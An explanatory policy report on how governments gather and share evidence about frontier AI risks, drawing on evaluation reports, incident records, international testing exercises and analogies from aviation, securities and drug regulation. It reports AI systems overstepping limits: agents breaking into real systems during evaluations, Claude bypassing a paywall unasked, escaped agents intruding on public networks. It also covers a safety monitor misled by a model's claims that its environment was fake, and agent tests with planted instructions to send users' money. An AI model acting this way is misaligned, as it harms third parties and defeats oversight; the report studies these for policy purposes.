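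Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious because if publishing the evidence helped every developer accelerate, it would worsen the risk that METR was trying to measure.

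In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to rely on an expert's verdict. An accountant can certify a company's books because accountants agree on how to do it, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence so they can debate what it means.

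Both arguments seem partly right to me, and they point towards showing the full report to a few officials bound to secrecy.

 

The US Congress could subpoena the report, as the blogger thezvi suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most foreign governments have no such power over Anthropic and would have to ask.

Besides the redactions, Anthropic withheld a few items from METR that it considered too sensitive, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could at least disclose these limits. A government that knows what is missing can lower its confidence in the affected findings, which it could not do with an ordinary system card.

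### Watching for harm at home

A government can inspect its own networks without a developer's permission. Its logs record which computers connected to a public system, when, and what they requested. They rarely show that the visitor was an AI agent, because an agent on a rented cloud server can look much like any other automated program. Australia's agencies did not recognise the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI told them.

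Logs are much more useful once investigators know when an incident happened, but they may not learn this for months. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare breach nearly three months afterward, and Anthropic took even longer to find the January attack. A government that wants to investigate such cases therefore needs to keep logs for at least a year, and it should help hospitals and small agencies do the same.

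Victims of intrusions by AI agents can be faster than the developer if they have good security teams, as Hugging Face was. They can preserve the intruder's files and show what it took, which is better evidence of real behaviour than most laboratory tests. But they may not be able to tell whose agent it was, and they may prefer to keep quiet. A government can offer forensic help in return for a copy of the findings.

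Outside researchers find incidents that no victim was equipped to detect, such as the one on the abandoned German wiki. They can only follow traces that agents leave in public, and in that case they found them months later. Evaluators can also search their own records. METR reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. A government could ask every laboratory on its territory that tests agents to run a similar search.

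Whistleblowers can reveal what happens inside a company. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it does not mention foreign governments. An engineer in San Francisco who contacts the Australian government therefore takes a greater personal risk than one who contacts California's attorney general. The engineer could also use the European AI Office's reporting channel, but European protections would be hard to enforce against an American employer.

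Some insiders speak publicly instead, which informs every government. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. An official cannot verify this claim from the statement alone, but can use it to decide what to ask OpenAI. An employee also sees only part of a company and may be wrong about the rest.

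Intelligence agencies can go further by intercepting communications or recruiting sources, but this has serious drawbacks. A developer cannot tell whether a foreign agency is looking for evidence of risk or stealing trade secrets, and an allied government caught spying could lose the access it already had. Officials may also be unable to use what they learn in a public warning or a court case.

Satellite images and data on electricity use and chip purchases are safer to collect, and they help governments estimate how much computing power a company has. But they would not have revealed the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

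### Models used only inside a company

The largest gap in this evidence concerns models that a developer uses internally but has not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Foreign officials could not buy access to them or download them. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5. Such self-reports are unreliable, and the pace of the company's progress only doubled, but they suggest that Anthropic's staff had a considerably better model than its customers did.

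Leaving out internal models can change the conclusion. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

A developer's internal use of its models can affect outsiders directly. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has confirmed that Claude got around a paywall without being asked, to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic says that Claude accessed no individual voter records. The owner of such a website might notice the visit but would have little chance of learning that it came from a project inside an AI company.

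Outside evaluators have been able to examine how developers use AI internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission, and reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. No Chinese developer took part in the four-company study, and the agents it assessed were soon out of date.

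A government that cannot see developers' internal models can still roughly estimate how far ahead of released models they are. Model 2 had finished training by the end of July and was still unreleased when METR published its assessment on 5 November, so Anthropic's internal models were at least three months ahead of what a customer could test. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, which means three months brings as much progress as six months used to. For an official who can test only open-weight models, AISI's figure for their lag adds another four to six months, putting that evidence about seven to nine months behind the best model in use.

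## Sharing evidence between governments

Other governments may have newer evidence than an official who can test only open-weight models. AISI has run OpenAI's latest models with their safeguards off, the AI Office has the companies' answers about their escaped agents, and Australia has logs of the Medicare breach. A plausible hypothesis is that governments readily share their testing methods but rarely share their findings about a particular model. The known channels mostly fit this hypothesis but cannot prove it, because two institutes could share findings in a confidential call without any public record.

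### The international network

Government testers meet mainly in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member and may not become one soon. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

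Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions in October and November 2024. The network acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them anyway because its members wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than find new results.

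A second exercise followed in February 2025, and then a third, on AI agents, which was the largest so far. Nine members took part, all except the United States. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking.

The members' fraud and leak tests used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. Others were innocent jobs with a hidden risk. An agent might open a file and find an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or have to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it refused the harmful request or did the innocent job safely. The better of the two models passed about 57% of the time in its best language, and the other about 35%.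 The best rates in an earlier exercise based on conversation were around 99%, although the models and topics were different.

Two more models graded the agents' behaviour, and native speakers checked the grades. The grading models disagreed with the native speakers 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. An institute that receives another institute's scores therefore needs to know who or what assigned them.

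In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two benchmarks and varied the settings. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

The published report calls the models A to F, so readers can learn how to repeat the tests but not which model was more likely to give away a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent testing was too new for the results to be the main point. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) likewise says that the aim was not to rank models. This is a fair reason to be careful with the scores. The participants knew which models they were running,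 so they did share findings with each other, but any of them could have tested those models alone.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which helps institutes make their results comparable. The guidance advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria when they compare models. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. Evaluators should then record each change to the prompts and its effect.

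However, the guidance covers only part of what governments need. It deals mainly with capability tests that others have built and that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, propensity and human uplift, as well as how to interpret results. Governments had the most to worry about in these areas in 2026. The network plans more work on agents, but so far its members have agreed only on the easier methods.

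There are also limits on how openly institutes can share their methods. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold jailbreak details and datasets on weapons and hacking. Members could still exchange these privately if they trusted each other to keep them safe.

### Britain and the United States

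The British and American institutes have had a closer relationship than those of any other two governments. Their April 2024 agreement covered joint tests, access to models, research findings and staff exchanges, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

The two governments signed a second memorandum in September 2025, which promises less. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* says that the institutes will work towards best practices, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities and exchange staff, but it does not mention sharing models or test results. It leaves existing agreements untouched, so the earlier promise may still formally apply. But the 2025 memorandum creates no legal obligations, and neither text prevented the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to keep new models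 from AISI.

The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a good counterexample to the hypothesis because it gave findings about a named model. But the model's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, so neither government had a developer of its own to protect, and neither needed Moonshot AI's goodwill as much as it needs that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Governments can also share findings by publishing them, and AISI does this more than most. Its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra named the models and were available to every government at once. After the Mythos test, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The following month, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, according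 to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia's institute was still being set up, so most of the information would probably go from Britain to Australia for some time.

### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed a narrower arrangement, a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York in September 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the next step was to define protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, but the summit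 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. He did not mention exchanging test results in the remarks reported by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the warning line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

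Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This promise is about how armed forces will behave and gives neither side any evidence about the other's models.

Governments can share only what they know over a warning line. In the incidents of 2026, companies and victims usually knew first. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That could give Washington more information to share. China's incident rules mainly cover networks inside China, so Beijing might not find out if a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's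 computer systems.

Rivalry will also make both sides cautious. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. If a warning explains how an agent escaped, a competitor can also learn from it what the agent can do. The line may be most useful when an escaped agent attacks a military or government network and the victim could mistake this for a deliberate attack by the other state. Both governments would then have a strong reason to use the line.

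### What companies and scientists exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange is open only to member companies. It covers jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, so a company that found a new one could warn its competitors before criminals tried it on their models.

The forum's categories of information to share do not include incidents. An agent that posts test answers on a German wiki reveals no new jailbreak and may show no dangerous capability, so a company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to share. No Chinese developer belongs to the forum, and officials depend on members choosing to tell them.

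The International AI Safety Report has the widest reach. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises its writers, and anyone can read it. This makes it useful to small governments that cannot employ a team to follow the research. But it summarises mostly published evidence, so it cannot include an unreleased model's test results or a confidential incident report. Models can also change a lot between editions.

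| Channel | Who belongs | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network | Ten members, without China | Testing methods; joint results, mostly with model names removed | Incident reports; routine findings on closed models |
| UK–US arrangement | AISI and CAISSI | Methods, staff exchanges and some joint findings on named models | Any duty to share |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Planned incident warnings and testing practices | Test results; so far, a public threshold for warnings |
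| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Governments; Chinese developers |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts; open to all readers | A summary of mostly published research | Confidential evidence; events since the last edition |

The hypothesis therefore needs two corrections. First, governments readily share basic methods but have agreed much less on how to test agents and safeguards. Second, they share findings about particular models when the developer consents or the model is open-weight, but they lack a routine way to pass on findings that a developer or home government would prefer to keep private.

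### What stops governments sharing

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, security interests and classified information. This might seem to prevent the AI Office from telling Australia anything OpenAI has told it.

The article does, however, preserve the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It also lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could therefore share OpenAI's answers about its agents with a foreign regulator once it had signed such an arrangement. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and AISI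 is a research body with no regulatory powers. Britain may need to create a regulator before it can receive information this way, whereas Australia's planned AI regulator should qualify.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle when the receiving country has developers of its own. Mistral is French, for example, so Anthropic might object if the European Commission sent Anthropic's answers about model security to the French government. The Commission could remove the details of how the security works and share only its conclusion, but the French government would then have to trust the Commission's judgment.

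Testers who depend on a developer's consent have another reason to be cautious about sharing findings. A developer that supplies a model with its safeguards off can make secrecy a condition, as Anthropic did with METR's embedded team. Even without a written condition, AISI would have to consider whether it might lose access to the next model if it passed on an unwelcome finding. The risk is smaller for the AI Office, which can demand access by law.

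A government that receives classified information normally needs the originator's consent before passing it on. If the NSA gave Britain its assessment of a model's hacking abilities, Britain could use it to protect its own networks but could not simply forward it to Canada or France. Britain's AISI might then have to repeat the test to get a result it could share.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

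In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. The New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

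Keeping such findings within a small group makes sense because just naming the vulnerable method might help a skilled attacker, who could ask another model to look for the same flaw.

But other governments use much of the same cryptography, and replacing it can take years. A country that does not know which method is weak may install it in a new tax system next month. The NSA also has mixed incentives, since it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It is unclear whether the US government has told any ally about the weakness.

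The US government could share its conclusion without revealing the method of attack. It could advise allies not to use a technique in new systems and tell them how urgently to replace it in old ones. Even this advice would give an attacker a hint, so it would work best to tell a few governments first and set a date for telling everyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

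### New York's possible channel to other states

American states face a smaller version of the same problem. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to send the state incident reports and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Other states will have no automatic access to those reports and summaries.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes sending these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal relies on New York's new AI office, DIGIT, being part of the state's Department of Financial Services, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. State financial regulators oversee many of the same companies and already have secure ways to exchange confidential material about them.

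This would save years of building a new system and persuading legislatures to approve it. Illinois and California could compare what a developer told each of them, and a state with no frontier AI law could see reports it has no power to demand. New York may also have test results to contribute. It has launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

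Even with the platform, a bank regulator in another state may have nobody who can interpret a report about an AI agent, and would need permission to show it to someone who can. Developers would also want to know whether another state's public records law could expose their reports. New York's high threshold for incidents would still exclude many break-ins like those of 2026, so the platform, though secure, would often have no reports to share.

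The proposal concerns American states, so it would not directly benefit foreign governments. But it suggests a cheaper approach than creating a new international body. A government could look for confidential channels that its financial, aviation or cybersecurity regulators already have with other countries, and ask what would have to change for those channels to carry AI reports.

### How countries investigate air accidents

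AI agents raise the question of which countries should hear about an accident and which can take part in the investigation. Civil aviation has working rules for this in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

Suppose an Airbus assembled in France, registered in Ireland and operated by a Turkish airline crashes in Kenya. Kenya has to investigate, or delegate the job to another country. It must notify Ireland, Turkey and France as soon as possible. Each of them can appoint an "accredited representative", who may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer.

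These representatives take part in the investigation and can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders and receive the relevant documents. They need Kenya's consent to publish what they learn. A country whose citizens died can also send an expert, who has more limited rights, including visiting the scene and seeing facts that Kenya has approved for release.

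Kenya should send out a preliminary report within 30 days. The other countries normally have 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report. Kenya must then change the report or, if a country wishes, attach that country's comments. It should publish the final report within a year if possible. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes.

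The annex also covers events that the country where they happened has not noticed. If two aircraft nearly collide over Kenya and Kenya does not know, the country that registered or operates the aircraft must tell Kenya. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and to let Australia take part in any American investigation of how the agent got out of control.

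But AI incidents differ from air crashes in who has the evidence. After a crash, the wreckage and flight recorders are usually in the country that leads the investigation. After an intrusion by an AI agent, the victim has network logs, but the developer has the model, its written reasoning and the records of the test. The country where the damage occurred might therefore have little to examine if it led the investigation. The developer's home government would need the power to make the company hand over its records, a power CAISSI does not have.

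Airliners must also carry recorders and display registration marks, which AI agents lack. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident or what investigation should follow, so an accredited representative who arrived three months later might find that the developer had deleted the records.

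AI investigations also differ from aircraft investigations in the secrets they could reveal. Investigating why a wing failed may expose a manufacturer's trade secrets, but reading the full record of an AI agent's break-in might teach an investigator how to attack a power station. Giving every affected country a seat would therefore require security checks or different levels of access.

Aviation's rules also work badly when a state has something to hide. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and investigators did not read its flight recorders until July. An AI incident involving a military model or an intelligence agency would probably face similar delays.

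### How securities regulators exchange confidential records

Financial regulators have solved more of the confidentiality problem. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted a multilateral memorandum on exchanging information for investigations, and more than 120 regulators have since signed it.

If Brazil's regulator suspects that someone traded on inside information through a broker in Singapore, it writes to Singapore's regulator, setting out the facts, the law it thinks the trader broke, the records it wants and how it will use them. Singapore's regulator then uses its own legal powers to obtain the account records, identify the person behind the account and, if necessary, question the broker.

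Singapore cannot refuse the request solely because the conduct would be legal there, and bank secrecy laws are not supposed to prevent it from helping. It can refuse on other grounds, such as harm to an essential national interest. Brazil must keep the records confidential and use them only for the stated investigation and related enforcement, unless Singapore agrees otherwise. If a court orders Brazil to hand them over, Brazil must tell Singapore before complying.

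The memorandum is not legally binding, but joining it is difficult. Other regulators first check that an applicant has the legal power to obtain, share and protect the records. Without this check, a regulator might promise in good faith to cooperate and later find that it has no right to send anything.

Many of the bodies that assess frontier models would fail such a test. AISI and CAISSI cannot compel a developer to provide records, so they could share only what a company had already given them, and only if the company's terms allowed it. The AI Office has the necessary powers, and DIGIT and Australia's planned regulator might too. An agreement modelled on IOSCO's might therefore start with a few regulators and exclude the two most experienced testing institutes, unless their governments gave them new powers.

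The request system also works best when a regulator already knows what to ask for. A regulator can spot unusual share trading in market data and ask about it, but Australia could not have asked about an intrusion it had not noticed. The memorandum encourages regulators to volunteer useful information, but an AI agreement would need to require disclosure when another country's systems were affected.

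Securities regulators also mostly ask about trades that have already happened. Old trading records seldom endanger anyone, but a method of getting a model to design a pathogen stays dangerous as long as people can use the model. AI regulators would therefore need to refuse more requests, or answer them with less detail.

Signing does not overcome rivalry either. China's securities regulator joined in 2007, but American regulators spent years unable to inspect the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because Beijing said the files might contain state secrets. The two countries reached a separate deal only in 2022, after the US Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. A government that wants evidence from Beijing or Washington may likewise need control over something the other side is afraid of losing.

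### The proposals of late 2026

Governments made several proposals for international AI oversight in late 2026. Some would help a government get evidence more directly than others.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

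The group does not include the United States or China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, but it could still pool useful evidence. The Commission receives reports under the AI Act, Australia has the records of the Medicare breach, and several signatories belong to the testing network. They could agree to warn one another about incidents without waiting for a global body, and Article 78 of the Act would allow the Commission to take part if the others could keep its information confidential. Together they would notice more incidents than any of them does alone, though they could still miss those that only the developer had noticed.

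Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign.

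The companies' signatures matter more than the short list of countries, because a developer can alert a foreign government without going through Washington. The call would be much more useful if the signatories agreed on which events require an alert and how soon to send it. Without a deadline, a company could wait three months to report a breach and still argue that it had kept its promise.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN could include the many countries that have no testing institute and belong to none of the smaller groups. But countries could take much of the year just to agree on what counts as a serious incident. His call also does not include a way for an oversight body to get models or records from companies whose governments did not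 want to cooperate.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The plan's main advantage over the 21-country statement and the Paris Call is that the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text until it required very little.

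The American objection is the largest obstacle to all of these. In September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. His administration has some reason for concern. Nearly all the companies that a global regulator would restrict are American or Chinese, and Washington may doubt that Beijing would apply the rules to its own developers as strictly. Foreign officials could also fine American companies using evidence those companies had shared in good faith.

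These objections are to shared rules on how companies build and release AI, and they apply much less to warnings about incidents. A government can tell another that an agent has entered its health database without accepting any limit on its own developers. The Trump administration seems to recognize this distinction, since it has proposed exchanging such warnings with China.

Agreeing on what to worry about may also help. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, argues that American, Chinese and European approaches are converging on a few extreme risks, on testing before release and on prompt incident reports. It recommends starting with narrow, practical measures, as countries did in aviation and nuclear safety. The article understates the remaining differences, because two governments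 can fear the same kind of attack and still not want to tell each other how close their own models are to being able to carry it out.

A duty to warn the affected country is probably the most realistic place to start. The United States would also benefit. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital's network, the developer might know weeks before the hospital did, and the US government would want the Chinese government to warn it.

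## Working out how much evidence is lost when governments do not share

A warning tells the affected country about one incident. Someone has to read several reports together to see that the same weakness keeps causing trouble, and if each government holds only one or two, nobody may notice the pattern. Simple arithmetic shows how much evidence governments can lose this way, though the incident figures are invented because nobody knows how often such failures happen.

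### Recognising a pattern

Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes six reportable incidents a year around the world. Each looks like an isolated glitch, and an analyst has to see three of them within a year to realise that they share a cause. If the incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this kind. When the average is m, the chance of three or more is:

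1 − e^−m × (1 + m + m²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the chance of getting no reports, one or two.

If a single office receives every report, m is 6, e^−6 is about 0.0025 and the bracket is 25, so the office has a 94% chance of recognising the fault that year. If a regulator receives only a fifth of the reports, m is 1.2, e^−1.2 is about 0.301 and the bracket is 2.92, so the regulator has only a 12% chance.

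If five such regulators each have about an 88% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all five miss it is 0.88⁵, or about 53%. The chance that at least one recognises it is therefore about 47%, compared with 12% for a single regulator. Any regulator that misses it will still not know about it unless one that recognised it shares the information.

| Reports a year worldwide | One regulator with a fifth of them | At least one of five such regulators | One office with all of them |
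|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Pooling reports makes the most difference for faults that are neither very common nor very rare. When a fault produces 30 reports a year, each regulator will probably spot it without pooling, but even an office that receives every report will usually miss a fault that produces only one a year.

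The one-year limit is strict, since a regulator can keep its old reports. Without the limit, an office that receives all the reports gets its third after six months on average, while a regulator that receives a fifth of them gets its third after two and a half years. The first of the five regulators to receive a third report does so after about 13 months. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a regulator working alone might recognise the fault only after most customers had moved to another model.

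The assumption of equal shares is also unrealistic. If one regulator received half the reports and four others an eighth each, the large one would have a 58% chance of recognising the fault in a year and each small one a 4% chance. Pooling would raise the chance to 94% for all five, so the small ones would gain far more.

Pooling also produces more false alarms. Suppose that, on average, two unrelated incidents a year happen to look like this fault. The office with all the reports would see three or more of these in 32% of years and raise a false alarm. Waiting for five reports instead of three would cut false alarms to about 5% of years, but would also lower the office's chance of recognising the real fault to 71%. That is still much better than the 47% chance for five separate regulators, at least one of which would raise a false alarm in about 4% of years.

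None of this helps with incidents that nobody notices. If half of the six go undetected, the office's chance falls from 94% to 58%, about as much as if it had lost half its members.

### Looking for rare behaviour

A government that runs only a few tests will probably miss a model's rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500.

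If p is the chance that something happens in one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Anthropic's rate, a government that makes 1,000 runs has a 4% chance of seeing at least one break-in. If ten governments each make 1,000 runs, there is a 35% chance that at least one of them sees a break-in. A single government would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance. If each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's Zero Energy test, they would cost nearly $12 million in total, more than CAISSI's budget for 2026.

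A small test without failures is therefore weak evidence. Under the statistical "rule of three", n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A government with 1,000 such runs could rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 330, but Anthropic's rate was 70 times lower than that.

The figure of 1 in 23,500 is only indicative. The break-ins in all six runs depended on misconfigured test environments. A government with a properly sealed test network could do a million runs and see no break-ins, even if the model was just as prone to attack. The runs were also not independent, because four of them came from one exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Counting those four as one incident gives 1 in 47,000.

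The rate also depends on which runs are counted. After finding a seventh run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Neither that figure nor 1 in 23,500 is the chance that Claude will attack someone in ordinary use, when it has its usual safeguards and has not been told to hack anything.

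The rate can be far higher in the wrong situation. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that resembled the real incidents but could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models usually wrote that the environment seemed fake.

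Even so, at a rate of 31%, a government would need only nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A government that knows what kind of situation produces the behaviour can therefore find it in a handful of runs, whereas it might miss it in tens of thousands of ordinary ones. A one-page description of how an incident happened may help it more than another government's entire set of clean test results.

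### When more tests add nothing

Pooling test results helps only if the tests measure the same thing. France might make 1,000 runs of one version of a model and see no failures, while Japan makes 1,000 runs of another version and sees 20. The combined failure rate would be 1%, which is wrong for both versions.

Small differences in test settings can matter as much as differences between models. Anthropic replayed the part of the Opus 4.7 incident in which the model had found the real company's website, and the model interacted with the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner to the site's output saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and adding a firmer note to the model's instructions reduced it to zero. Two institutes whose instructions differed by a sentence could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Averaging their scores would hide the useful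 finding that Opus 4.7 stops when clearly told it has no permission.

Institutes can report different results from the same runs if they score them differently. In most of the unmodified replays where Opus 4.7 touched the site, it only read pages or data. In the rest, it went further, for example by changing data or trying to get around a login. An institute that counted any contact would report 69% of all unmodified replays, while one that counted only the replays where the model went further would report 21%.

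Extra tests also add little when every tester has the same blind spot. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reads records of models' actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it was misled by Mythos 5's repeated written statements that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. Ten governments using that monitor in the same way would probably all have missed the attack, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

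If several governments' institutes buy their tests from one company, a mistake by that company can affect all their results. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that one outside partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

### What medicines regulators gain by pooling

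Medicines regulators have long pooled reports of suspected side effects. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the World Health Organization's database of these reports, VigiBase. VigiBase takes reports from more than 160 countries and held about 42.4 million of them at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

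Analysts search such databases for "signals", meaning side effects that people report unusually often with a particular drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If 2% of reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.2% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 10. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted a signal only when there were at least five reports and the ratio was too far above 1 for chance to easily explain. A signal is a reason to investigate and does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

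One country may never collect enough reports on a rare treatment. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, a study of bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug with a blood thinner, used VigiBase because the combination is too uncommon to study in any single national system.

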